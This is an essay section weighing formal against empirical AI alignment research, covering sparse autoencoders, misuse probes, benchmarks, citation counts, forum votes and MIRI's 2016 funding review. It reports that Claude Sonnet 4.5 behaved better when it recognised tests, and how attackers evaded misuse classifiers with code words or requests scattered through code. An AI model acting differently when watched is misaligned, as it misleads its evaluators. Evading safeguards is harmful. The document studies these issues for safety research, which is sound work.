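The charge that formal work gets more attention than its results justify is comparative, so it depends on how often experiments produce useful results. Interpretability is a good test case because its researchers have spent years studying the insides of neural networks, and several have published frank accounts of what they gained. Most interpretability researchers work by observation and experiment, though some, such as those who use singular learning theory, start from theorems.

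Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal activity. A developer who could do this might find a hidden goal or a plan to deceive before the model acted on it. The most ambitious groups hoped to reverse-engineer whole networks, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from machine code.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

For every token (a word or part of a word) it processes, a language model produces long lists of numbers called activations. These are hard to interpret one at a time, because the unit that produces each number can respond to unrelated things. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes the most famous example, a unit in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network with more concepts than units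 represents each concept as a pattern across many units, called a direction, and that these patterns overlap.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to separate the overlapping patterns. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues describe the method as finding sparse, linear reconstructions of a model's activations.

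1. From a list of activations x, calculate the strengths f₁, …, fₘ of m features. No strength can be negative, and m is usually much larger than the number of activations.
2. Reconstruct x as f₁d₁ + … + fₘdₘ plus a constant, where each dᵢ is a direction that the autoencoder has learned.
3. Use gradient descent to reduce the squared reconstruction error plus λ(f₁ + … + fₘ). The added term makes it costly to use many features at once.

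Researchers then look at the text on which each feature is strongest and try to name what it represents.

Suppose a network represents three concepts with only two numbers, using the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The activations (2, 0) could mean that the first concept has strength 2 and the others are absent. They could also mean strengths of 3, 1 and 1, because equal amounts of all three directions cancel out. Training steers the autoencoder toward the single concept because the penalty grows with the sum of the strengths, which is 2 instead of 5. That is the right choice only if few concepts tend to be present at once. The penalty also lowers the estimated strengths. If a concept's true strength is 1 and λ is 0.4, the loss is lowest at a strength of 0.8. Rajamanoharan and colleagues designed their version of the autoencoder to reduce such biases.

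### Google DeepMind's tests on practical tasks

According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, the company's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. The team mainly measured how accurately a limited number of features could reconstruct a model's activations. Accuracy improved, but the team did not know how accurate a reconstruction had to be to be useful.

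In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, tested the autoencoders on the practical task of detecting prompts in which a user asks for something harmful, including prompts with a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get round a model's safeguards. Their baseline was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and flags the prompt if the total is high enough. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks absent from the training data. They expected probes that used only a few autoencoder features to do better on the new data, because such probes would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

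Given one harmful and one harmless prompt at random, the ordinary linear probe scored the harmful one higher at least 99.9% of the time, even on the new data. No single autoencoder feature could fit the training examples properly, but probes that used about 20 features could. These probes did well on similar data but clearly worse on the new data, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The autoencoders also seemed to discard relevant information. A linear probe given only the reconstructed activations ranked pairs correctly about 0.2 percentage points less often on familiar data and 4.8 points less often on the new data, where it got about one pair in 20 wrong. Further training of the autoencoder on chat data reduced the loss on new data only to 3.9 points.

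The autoencoders did help find faults in the data. One feature separated the two classes by responding to question marks, because only the harmless examples contained questions. Removing such clues also helped the linear probe, so the comparison slightly understates what the autoencoders contributed. Smith and colleagues were also unsure whether even a perfect autoencoder should outperform the probe at this task, since harmful intent may not reduce to a few simple concepts.

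Other groups' results were similar. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports that adding autoencoders to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve results, and that simpler tools were about as good at finding faulty data. It also notes that the few earlier successes were each based on a single example. Anthropic researchers found a slight advantage for autoencoders in detecting biological misuse, but Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that linear probes worked better for its purpose.

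DeepMind's team moved most of its effort away from sparse autoencoders, and Smith and colleagues suggested that the field had over-invested in them. Critics say the same of formal work, but in this case experimenters were talking about an experimental method. Evidently, a line of research can attract more effort than its results justify even without theorems.

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, now disputes even the premise, arguing that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic image model. He reports that after ordinary improvements to the design, 99–100% of the units in the last layer are easy to interpret. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that individual units could steer a language model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, though they usually detected harmful text less well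 than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Cammarata presents his view as a working hypothesis. If it is right, researchers spent years building tools to untangle networks they could have studied directly, and the experiments did not reveal this for a long time.

### From complete explanations to useful tools

DeepMind's team now starts from a problem that matters for safety, chooses a similar task that can be measured on current models, and tries the simplest methods first. It calls this approach "pragmatic interpretability".

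Its leading example comes from Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Jack Lindsey's team found a direction in the model's activations associated with recognising tests, and when they subtracted it while the model ran, the measured rate rose to about 8%. Some of that rise could be a side effect of altering the activations, a difficulty that Google DeepMind acknowledges. But the 0% was clearly misleading, and the team discovered this without fully explaining how the model works. A single pair of contrasting prompts was enough to find the direction, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

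Anthropic has since developed a way to translate activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truthful description, so a description could help the second copy and still mislead a person. The team therefore checked its findings by other methods. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model apparently believed it was being tested but did not say so.

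On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term goal of fully explaining neural networks. It now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes their written reasoning less useful for monitoring. Another is that investigators need to know why models have misbehaved, for example by attacking real computer systems. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

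Interpretability has therefore reached level 4 (use in deployed systems), but mostly through partial methods. The ambitious programme produced tools that many researchers used (level 3) and explained some specific behaviours (level 2), but it did not come close to its original goal.

### Detectors in use at Google and Anthropic

Linear probes and related methods soon had a commercial use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes research that informed the probes Google uses to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Four of its seven authors had also worked on DeepMind's negative results. Probes reuse activations the model already computes, and the best ones performed about as well as classifiers built from large language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

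Probes had to be adapted to work on long documents. Suppose ten harmful tokens each score 5 and every other token scores 0. The average is 0.5 in a prompt of 100 tokens but only 0.005 in one of 10,000, so a probe that averages scores will miss the harmful tokens in the longer prompt. Kramár and colleagues had more success with probes that use the highest-scoring token or short passage, but their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

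Anthropic has used classifiers since 2025 to block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic and increased computation by 23%. Attackers could get around it by scattering a request through computer code or by asking for the answer in code words. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a replacement in which a probe screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a stronger classifier that reads the question and answer together. In a trial on real traffic, the replacement flagged 0.05% of exchanges without blocking them. It used about a fortieth of the computation needed to run one large classifier on everything.

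People spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the new system, and none found a single method that drew detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. This is good evidence that attacks have become harder, but not that they are impossible. Participants in the same bounty programme had also found no such method against an intermediate version, but expert testers outside the programme then found several. Some of the reported improvements also rest on small counts. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the old design, and 2 in 226,000 queries to a design that read questions and answers together. At the old rate, they would have found about four in the smaller sample, so chance could account for the difference.

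These detectors are a clear level 4 success for empirical safety work. But they mainly stop people from misusing a model, whereas the formalists worry most about a model that pursues its own goals. Developers can collect or write thousands of harmful requests to train a detector. They have far fewer examples of a capable model scheming, and they can't collect any from a model that hides its plans successfully.

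### Safer models or merely more capable ones

Experimenters often report progress as a higher score on a safety benchmark. In *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper, Richard Ren and colleagues asked how much of that progress was actually progress in safety. They collected the scores of dozens of language models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most, which gave each model a single score for general capability. Finally, they calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability.

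Scores on many of the benchmarks correlated strongly with model capability. The correlation was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, so a developer could raise the score by training a larger model. Other benchmarks, including some for bias and sycophancy, had a weak or negative correlation with capability. Checking benchmarks against capability is still a useful method, although the models and several of the benchmarks in the study are now obsolete.

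A rise in a benchmark score should therefore be credited to safety research only to the extent that it exceeds what greater capability would have produced. Suppose a new model scores 80 where its predecessor scored 70, and its general capability alone would predict 78. At most 2 of the 10 points are then due to safety research. The other 8 may still make the model safer in use, but greater capability would have produced them anyway. Experiments that hold the model fixed avoid this problem. Cunningham and colleagues did this by comparing answers obtained through their classifiers with those of an unprotected model.

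### How often anyone checks the experiments

Demonstrated payoff also depends on outsiders using or confirming the work. Navaie's pilot study, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (July 2026), examined ten alignment papers: four on RLHF, three on safety testing, two on interpretability and one on robustness. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim.

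With so few papers, the true rate could be as high as 27.8%, the upper end of Navaie's 95% confidence interval. He also coded all the papers himself, and a study with at least 30 papers and a second coder is still in progress. The measure also misses replications that appear after the original paper, as they usually do. For example, several groups tested the usefulness of sparse autoencoders within a few years. The pilot does suggest that alignment researchers seldom arrange an outside check before they publish. It included no formal work, so it cannot show whether formal or empirical work is worse. Anyone can now have a computer check a proof, but there is no comparable shortcut for repeating an expensive experiment on a company's private model.

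### The charge that experimenters study what is easy to measure

Defenders of formal work argue that experimenters get results by avoiding the central problem. Wentworth compares experimenters to the drunk searching under the streetlight. Arb Research acknowledges a similar bias in its broad survey of the field, which tries to include early work that is hard to assess but mostly captures "legible work on legible problems". That bias would make any count of results favor the experimenters.

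The Sonnet 4.5 tests show how the problem can arise. Misaligned behaviour in a test is easy to count, but the count was reassuringly low partly because the model's awareness of the test suppressed that behaviour. In a more capable model, test awareness might be hidden too well for researchers to find the corresponding direction in the model's activations and subtract it.

Google DeepMind replies that researchers can seldom study future systems directly, so they have to choose a substitute and keep checking whether it still resembles the real problem. It warns of a lie detector that catches only models that openly write that they are about to lie, which would do very well on a benchmark but fail against real deception. The team's rule is to use a task only if success at it would make researchers more confident about the final goal. This rule is a good answer to the charge that experimenters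 measure things merely because they can. Theorists also choose problems they can solve, as ARC did when it began with random networks.

The remaining disagreement is about timing. Where no good substitute exists yet, DeepMind's team usually advises waiting until models are capable enough to study. Many formalists fear that the first serious failure could be irreversible, and if so, somebody has to work on the problem before experiments can help. But that urgency doesn't make any particular theory more likely to succeed.

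### Formal work or untestable claims

The record follows testability more closely than it follows formality.

| Line of work | Main product | What researchers tested it against | Levels reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimisation | Training method derived by algebra | People's choices between answers | 4 |
| Misuse probes and classifiers | Trained detectors | Attacks and real traffic | 4 |
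| Sparse autoencoders | Trained decompositions of activations | Reconstruction error, later practical tasks | 3, with some 2 |
| ARC's estimates from weights | Theorem and algorithm | Random sampling | 1 |
| Infra-Bayesianism | Theorems | A few small experiments | 1, with some 3 |

Sparse autoencoders are the most informative case. The work was empirical from the start, and researchers tried to lower reconstruction error, but that did not measure anything people outside the field needed. Progress became easier to judge once Smith and colleagues compared the autoencoders with a simple alternative on a practical task. A critic who objected to formality itself would have been suspicious of direct preference optimisation but satisfied with another year of reductions in reconstruction error.

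A good test does not guarantee useful results. ARC had one, and its estimates did worse than sampling on deep networks. But the test let ARC find this out, whereas nobody knows what result would count against much of the theory of ideal agents.

Formal work is still behind on average because, unlike most experiments, much of it concerns systems that do not exist. These five cases are also only a selection, and a fair comparison would need a count of results per researcher. They support a narrower complaint than the usual one, against research, whether formal or empirical, that goes on for years without a test it could fail.

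## Papers, citations and forum attention

Recent figures on conference papers and citations mostly count against the claim that formal alignment work gets too much attention. Forums are harder to judge because a lot of formal work has appeared there, but nobody seems to have compared how readers vote on it with how they vote on other work.

### Every paper at three conferences

The broadest count covers the three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. In 2026 a small grant-funded project classified all 55,794 papers that they had accepted from 2019 through ICML 2026. A language model read each title and abstract and assigned the paper to one of four classes: AI safety (misalignment and the risks of the most advanced models), truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subdomains.

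It found 2,328 safety papers, or 4.2% of the total. These are some of the subdomains.

| Subdomain | What researchers do | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Explain models from their internal activity | 657 | 28.2% |
| Alignment training | Train models to behave as intended | 457 | 19.6% |
| Red-teaming | Attack models to find their faults | 286 | 12.3% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervise systems that know more than their supervisors | 164 | 7.0% |
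| Agent foundations | Develop theories of ideal agents | 27 | 1.2% |
| AI control | Limit the damage a misaligned model could do | 9 | 0.4% |
| Model organisms | Train models to misbehave in order to study them | 5 | 0.2% |

Interpretability has 24 times as many papers as agent foundations, but paper counts are an unreliable guide to interest. AI control and model organisms, in the last two rows of the table, are prominent experimental topics, yet both have fewer papers than agent foundations. This is partly because they are newer, but many of the people who work on them also publish elsewhere.

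The number of safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, even without that year's NeurIPS. Similar growth shrank the share of agent foundations in Silva's separate count of ten conferences. Silva's share for 2020 is based on only 6 of 34 papers, so chance could have changed it a lot, but even half that share would be far above the 2025 level. The two counts roughly agree on the overall share of agent foundations (1.2% and 1.7%), but this agreement is less reassuring because both relied on language models, which may misread the same abstracts in the same way.

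Most of the growth came from people outside the established safety organisations. The 2026 project searched the full text of safety papers for links to a list of such organisations and their funders. It found a link in 5 of the 9 papers from 2019, but only 150 of the 954 from 2026. Agent foundations developed inside those organisations, whereas the newcomers presumably came mostly from ordinary machine learning and brought its experimental methods.

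Agent foundations' small share of papers is more likely due to a low number of submissions than to reviewers' tastes. *SnapJudge* found that ICLR submissions with proofs did better than those without. That result covers all of machine learning, so it does not show how reviewers treat agent foundations, but it gives no sign that they reject work for being formal. Confirming that submissions are few would require classifying the rejected papers too.

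### Formal work that the count misses

Agent foundations is only one branch of formal work. Each paper gets a single subdomain, so a theorem about debate would probably be counted under scalable oversight, and the derivation of direct preference optimisation under alignment training. A theorem about random networks might not count as safety at all. The project also left out workshop papers, preprints, company reports and forum posts, and acknowledged that much safety research appears only in those forms. The papers that introduced logical induction and the off-switch game are also missing because both came out before 2019 and at other venues.

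ETO, which tracks trends in technology research, explains in *How we define AI safety tools* that it had to write its own definition of AI safety because the field has no authoritative journal, no category of its own in the main research repositories and no widely accepted standard for what belongs.

The true share of formal work among safety papers could easily be several times 1.2%, but it is very unlikely to rival the largest experimental topics. For formal work to reach 5%, the classifier would have to have filed another 89 formal papers under other subdomains, or about one in 26 of the remaining papers, which is quite plausible. For formal work to equal interpretability, the classifier would have to have misfiled 630, nearly four times the number of papers on scalable oversight.

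Preprints show a similar pattern. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a 2026 timeline of the field, searched the preprint server arXiv for phrases associated with each topic. Safety preprints rose from 351 in 2021 to 3,813 in 2025, with each paper counted once. Those on interpretability rose from 69 to 657 (the match with the conference total is a coincidence). The search found very few on agent foundations before 2024, but the name is newer than the research, so the search misses older papers that never used it. It therefore undercounts formal work most in the years when that work was most prominent.

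Conference acceptances are now evidence against the claim that formalism gets more attention than its results justify. In 2020, about one in six safety papers was on agent foundations, and a critic could reasonably have said that the topic received a lot of attention. Its share is now so small that a critic would have to point to some other kind of attention.

### Citations depend on how many people are writing

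*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) began its survey of influential alignment research with four "seed papers", chosen by expert judgement and for having more than 1,000 citations each on Google Scholar. All four are empirical. One is a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues on learning from human preferences, and the other three, from 2021 and 2022, describe training language models to be helpful or to follow instructions. These four papers are not a fair sample of the field, because the survey was about human values in AI and a search on that topic had no need to cover theorems.

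The two formal papers from 2016, on logical induction and the off-switch game, are fairer to compare with Christiano's because they are of similar age and equally central to their own area. Neither has close to 1,000 citations. An extra year or the choice of database is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

Far more papers could cite work on RLHF than work on agent foundations, so lower citation counts don't show that readers found the formal papers less valuable. *A genealogy of AI safety* found 25 preprints on RLHF and related methods from 2021 and 1,777 from 2025, with a total of 3,130 over the five years. If a third of them cited Christiano's paper, it would gain more than 1,000 citations. Silva found 37 conference papers on agent foundations, so *Logical Induction* would gain only 37 citations from them even if every one cited it.

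Many RLHF citations also have little to do with alignment. Developers adopted the method because it made chatbots more useful, and *A genealogy of AI safety* argues that it stopped being a safety topic once it became standard practice. Citing RLHF in a paper on better customer service, for example, is not the kind of attention to alignment that the dispute is about. Separating citations by alignment researchers from the rest would make the comparison fairer and probably narrow the gap.

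*Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) offers some evidence of the experimental literature's reach. It found that papers on the safety of large language models influenced more than four scientific fields on average, including fields as distant as materials science. It did not examine formal alignment work separately. Most users of logical induction are other theorists, so its citations probably come from a narrower range of fields.

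The direct preference optimisation paper is the obvious exception to any rule about how much attention formal papers get. It centres on a derivation and has thousands of citations, presumably because developers had a use for the method. There is no sign that the equations attracted readers, though they did not keep readers away.

Citation counts have flaws that affect experimental work too. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database whose creator started with about 350 papers, collected some 8,000 others that cited at least three of them, and kept those that Anthropic's language model Claude confidently classified as being about safety. The creator warned that this method under-represents blog posts and anything not on arXiv. A commenter pointed out that it had also missed some well-known interpretability reports. Anthropic's researchers had published them on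 their own website, and the arXiv versions had almost no citations. Formal work on forums has the same problem, probably to a greater degree.

Formal work has fewer total citations than experimental papers of the same age, and the gap has widened since 2020 as the RLHF literature has grown about seventyfold. It is still an open question whether formal work also gets fewer citations per researcher, and the raw totals are not enough to answer it.

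### How closed is the safety literature?

A small group can cite itself heavily, as string theorists did, so it would help to know how much alignment researchers work with people outside their group. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They labelled each paper as safety, ethics or both, based on its keywords, and labelled each author based on their papers. Then they mapped which authors had written papers together.

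Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations joined authors with the same label. A chain of at most five collaborations connected 16.9% of the pairs made up of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled at random. They concluded that the two communities are deeply insular.

The headline figure probably overstates the divide. The study labels authors by their papers, so co-authors tend to share a label because they share a paper, even if nobody prefers to work with their own side. Shuffling the labels does not remove this effect. In the study's data, 51% of authors with at least two papers had a mixed record, which is also hard to reconcile with a deep split. The gap in chains of collaboration is modest, but it is better evidence.

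A more basic limit for the dispute about mathematics is that the study separates safety from ethics but not formal from empirical work. A theorem about shutdown and an experiment on jailbreaks would both count as safety. Roytburg and Miller also chose to study co-authorship because they considered citations a noisier signal, so their network cannot show where a paper's citations come from. The method would be easy to adapt, though. Someone could label the same authors by whether they mainly write proofs or run experiments, and see whether theorists are more isolated than other groups of specialists of similar size.

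### How votes work on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

Much formal alignment work appears first, or only, on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. LessWrong is a public forum about reasoning and AI that grew out of Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing. The Alignment Forum, created in 2018, is for alignment research. Only approved members can post there directly, and its posts also appear on LessWrong.

Readers vote posts up or down, and some votes count more than others. Users gain voting power as others vote for their contributions, and anyone can cast a "strong" vote that is worth more than an ordinary one. If a newcomer's ordinary vote were worth 1 point and a veteran's strong vote 7, strong votes from three veterans would add 21 points to a post, more than ordinary votes from 20 newcomers. Votes by Alignment Forum members produce a second score. For example, *What are good alignment conference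 papers?* (adamShimi, 2021) had 12 points on LessWrong and 9 on the Alignment Forum.

This system could favour formal work for several reasons. Veterans have more influence, and many of them joined when alignment was commonly presented as a mathematical problem. No referees ask for experiments, so a writer can post a definition and a partial proof and invite others to finish it. One person can do that in a week without a computing budget, whereas a large experiment may need a team. Voting takes only a moment, so readers can reward a post they admire but would never use.

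There are also reasons to expect the opposite. Forum readers can object in public within hours, as Altair's critic did, and a long proof may go unread. Researchers at AI companies post their experiments on the same sites and compete for the same votes. Theorists can also earn high scores for posts that contain no formal theory. Wentworth works on the mathematics of abstraction, but his popular streetlight post was an essay in plain prose.

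Only a proper sample could settle this, such as every Alignment Forum post from 2019 and 2025, classified as formal or empirical by people who cannot see the scores or the authors' names. Typical scores for the two groups could then be compared within each year, and comparing posts by the same author would help remove the effect of fame. Until someone does this, a list of popular formal posts is no better evidence than a list of famous theorems that turned out to be useful. The claim that forum voters favour formal work is plausible but unproven, both before 2020 and after.

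### What people wrote on the forums

The number of posts is easier to establish than their popularity, but it measures what writers produce rather than what readers reward. In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) collected 2,138 articles from the Alignment Forum and 707 alignment papers from arXiv. They used a program to convert each title and abstract into a list of numbers that reflects its subject, then sorted the articles into five clusters with similar numbers. They gave the program no information about subfields or authorship, and named the clusters afterwards, partly based on the most frequent authors in each.

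In one study's breakdown of 3,201 articles, the largest cluster was "alignment foundations", with 988 articles, or 31%. The study describes this cluster as the search for formal and robust conceptual foundations. The two clusters it classes as applied research, on agents trained by reinforcement learning and on systems such as language models, had 1,160 articles between them. Theoretical work tended to appear on the Alignment Forum and applied work on arXiv.

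In 2022, formal work was a leading part of the alignment research on the forum but a marginal part of that in conference proceedings. This difference may explain some of the disagreement between critics who think theory is everywhere and defenders who think hardly anyone does it. The two literatures also seem to have been separate. When Shimi asked forum readers in 2021 to recommend good conference papers on alignment, the only answer came from a researcher who offered his own.

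The 31% figure needs some discounting because a short forum post counted as much as a conference paper that took a year, and the collection held three forum posts for every arXiv paper. The cluster also included conceptual writing without theorems and, most importantly, depended on very few people.

| Cluster | Articles | Articles by the five most frequent authors | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
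| Alignment foundations | 988 | 444 | 45% |
| Agents trained by reinforcement learning | 567 | 163 | 29% |
| Language models and similar systems | 593 | 75 | 13% |

The shares are upper limits, since an article by two of the five counts twice. Stuart Armstrong alone had 154 articles in the foundations cluster. A few frequent posters can therefore make a forum look full of formal work, even if most readers and researchers care about something else. The supply can also fall quickly if they stop. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, who came second and third with 95 and 94 articles, both worked at MIRI, which turned from technical research to communications and policy in 2024.

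### One year's output, agenda by agenda

A more recent review by Arb Research covers work from the year to the end of November 2025. According to its *Methodology* page, the reviewers considered every Alignment Forum post, every LessWrong post about AI, all arXiv papers that mentioned terms such as "AI alignment" in the title or abstract, and all papers by about 120 safety researchers. They then chose by hand what to include. The review should treat formal work more fairly than conference counts do, because forum posts can qualify.

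The review lists 10 outputs for agent foundations, 10 for natural abstractions (theories of which concepts different minds will share), 6 for the programme behind infra-Bayesianism and 5 for ARC's estimates from weights. Its "Theory" section has 65 in total, compared with 57 for red-teaming and 34 for tests of what models can do. The review has about 800 links, so theory makes up roughly 8%. Some of those links are not research outputs, which would make theory's share a little higher. But not all of the 65 are mathematics. The 10 for agent foundations include Altair's essay on the field's methods and a report on a fellowship programme.

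Formal and conceptual theory has a share of 8%, several times that of agent foundations at conferences but about a quarter of the foundations cluster's share in 2022. The size of the fall is uncertain because the categories and selection methods differ, but a fall is consistent with the conference counts and the departure of MIRI's theorists.

Whether 8% is too much depends on the baseline. The review lists only 18 outputs for adjusting models during or after training, although it estimates that more than 500 full-time equivalents do this kind of work. Most of the theory programmes have between one and ten people. Theorists are heavily over-represented per person. But the review was meant to describe every line of research, so a programme with three people gets its own entry, and company staff do a lot of unpublished work. A student who used the review to choose a topic would see theory as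 a larger part of the field than its staffing suggests, even if nobody favoured it for its mathematics.

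## How one funder judged formal research it found hard to evaluate

Forum votes and citations take almost no effort to give, but a funder that makes a large grant gives up other uses for the money. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, recommended four general-support grants to MIRI between 2016 and 2020, totalling $14.6 million. It explained the first at unusual length and published most of the expert reviews behind it, so we can look for signs that impressive mathematics swayed its judgement.

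### The 2016 review

In 2016, MIRI had a budget of about $2 million a year. Open Philanthropy found MIRI's research hard to assess, partly because it often fell outside any academic field, and set up a review of five recent results. MIRI proposed results it thought noteworthy, and Open Philanthropy asked it to favour work by newer staff, to see what an additional researcher might contribute.

Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei, Christopher Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who later co-wrote the paper on mathiness in machine learning, took part as technical advisers. Two of them read each of the four papers. The same papers were also divided among eight outside reviewers, seven of them computer science professors. The fifth result, an early version of logical induction, was still confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the funder's officer for AI risk, reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100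 hours trying to understand how MIRI's agenda would make AI safer.

The reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. After talking to its advisers, the funder compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers also agreed strongly that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. (Transformative AI means, roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did.)

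One paper, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was an exception to the general verdict. It concerns a program that may install a new version of itself only after proving that the new version is safe. The new version will have to approve its own successor, so the program must trust proofs made by a system much like itself. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent logical system this powerful cannot prove its own consistency, which rules out complete trust. Fallenstein and Kumar's approach gives each version a limited number of levels, so a program with ten levels can check a successor with nine, which can check one with eight. They implemented the logic for this in HOL, an existing system for checking proofs, but did not build a self-updating program.

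In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), an outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to immediately start a project like the work reviewed. One of the advisers called that work the most impressive from MIRI they knew of, but rated it "less promising than usual" as safety research. This adviser expected advanced AI to rely on rules of thumb instead of proving theorems, and also thought there were easier ways around the problem.

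Another paper was about predicting the results of computations when the answers arrive after longer and longer delays. If the answer to question n takes eⁿ steps to arrive, a predictor at step one million has seen only 13 answers, too few to learn which strategy works best. The paper therefore assumed that one of the available strategies was optimal, and proved that an algorithm would eventually do as well as it. One outside reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. Another found gaps in the central proof, and estimated that an expert would need a couple of weeks to replicate the results and a month or two to write up a correct argument. Both thought the assumptions were too unrealistic for the result to be of much use.

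### MIRI's forecasts and replies

Before the reviews began, the funder asked MIRI to predict them. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, published the forecasts he had made as MIRI's executive director. The table compares his probabilities for the outside reviews with what the reviewers thought.

| Paper | Good | Indifferent | Bad | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
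| Fallenstein and Kumar's proof system | 10% | 65% | 25% | One outside review, very favourable |
| "Optimal Predictors" | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed, including the advisers' reviews |
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | 60% | 20% | Two outside reviews, neither impressed |
| Predictions with delayed answers | 8% | 57% | 35% | Two outside reviews, both critical |

Soares correctly predicted that most reviewers would not be impressed, but he gave the paper they liked best only a 10% chance of a good review. He had also written that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result on delayed answers incorrect, apart from typos. The reviewer who found gaps in the proof suspected it could be repaired, and MIRI later published clarifications.

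MIRI had warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they would not have time for enough discussion. If so, the poor reviews are weak evidence about how much progress it made. But a group that had made no progress could give the same warning, and an outsider who discounted the reviews would have little evidence except the group's own opinion of its work.

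MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and most of the criticisms reasonable. It defended two of the weaker papers as steps towards something better. "Inductive Coherence" showed how to assign probabilities that respect logical relations, for example by never giving two incompatible claims a combined probability above 100%. The paper on delayed answers showed how to learn from observed frequencies, such as how often a digit of π is a 7. The simplest methods for these two tasks did not work together, and attempts to combine their advantages led to logical induction. MIRI released that result within weeks, so the reviewers probably did underrate the papers as preparation for it, though most of them had not seen the result and could hardly have known this.

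Soares also answered some of the objections to the research itself. A reviewer had complained that the algorithm in "Inductive Coherence" was useless in practice because its running time grows doubly exponentially. Soares replied that earlier ideals of reasoning could not be computed at all, so an algorithm of any speed was progress. Another reviewer preferred research like double Q-learning, which corrects overoptimism in a common reinforcement learning method. Soares agreed that this was worthwhile, but expected other machine-learning researchers to do it anyway, so MIRI could add more by working on problems they would neglect. This is a good reason to divide the labour, but it does not show that the neglected problems matter.

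Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, was himself sceptical of difficult mathematics. In comments written before the reviews, which Soares published alongside his own comments, Yudkowsky said that MIRI was "flailing around" wherever its solutions looked like hard proofs. He thought any technique that eventually helped make a real AI system safe would probably have a core simple enough to explain in three paragraphs, and that reviewers would think they could have come up with it themselves. He expected most of the benefit to come from stating problems clearly enough for people to see that they were unsolved. On this view, a funder that rewarded technical difficulty would encourage the wrong work.

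### Why the funder gave $500,000

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let it hire four to six more researchers. It decided against this mainly because it doubted the value of agent foundations. It thought one could make a case for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose $500,000 for one year because that best signalled its attitude.

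Most of the funder's reasons for giving MIRI any money had little to do with the quality of the theorems. MIRI had been writing about the problem of giving AI the right values since at least 2001, when few others paid it much attention, and the advisers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for this. MIRI had also helped other researchers and organisations get started, and its staff had spent a lot of time on the review. The funder hoped that the research would improve, particularly because some staff had begun a programme closer to machine learning. The funder might also have misjudged the work, since few people were qualified to assess it. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems longest, was the most optimistic about MIRI.

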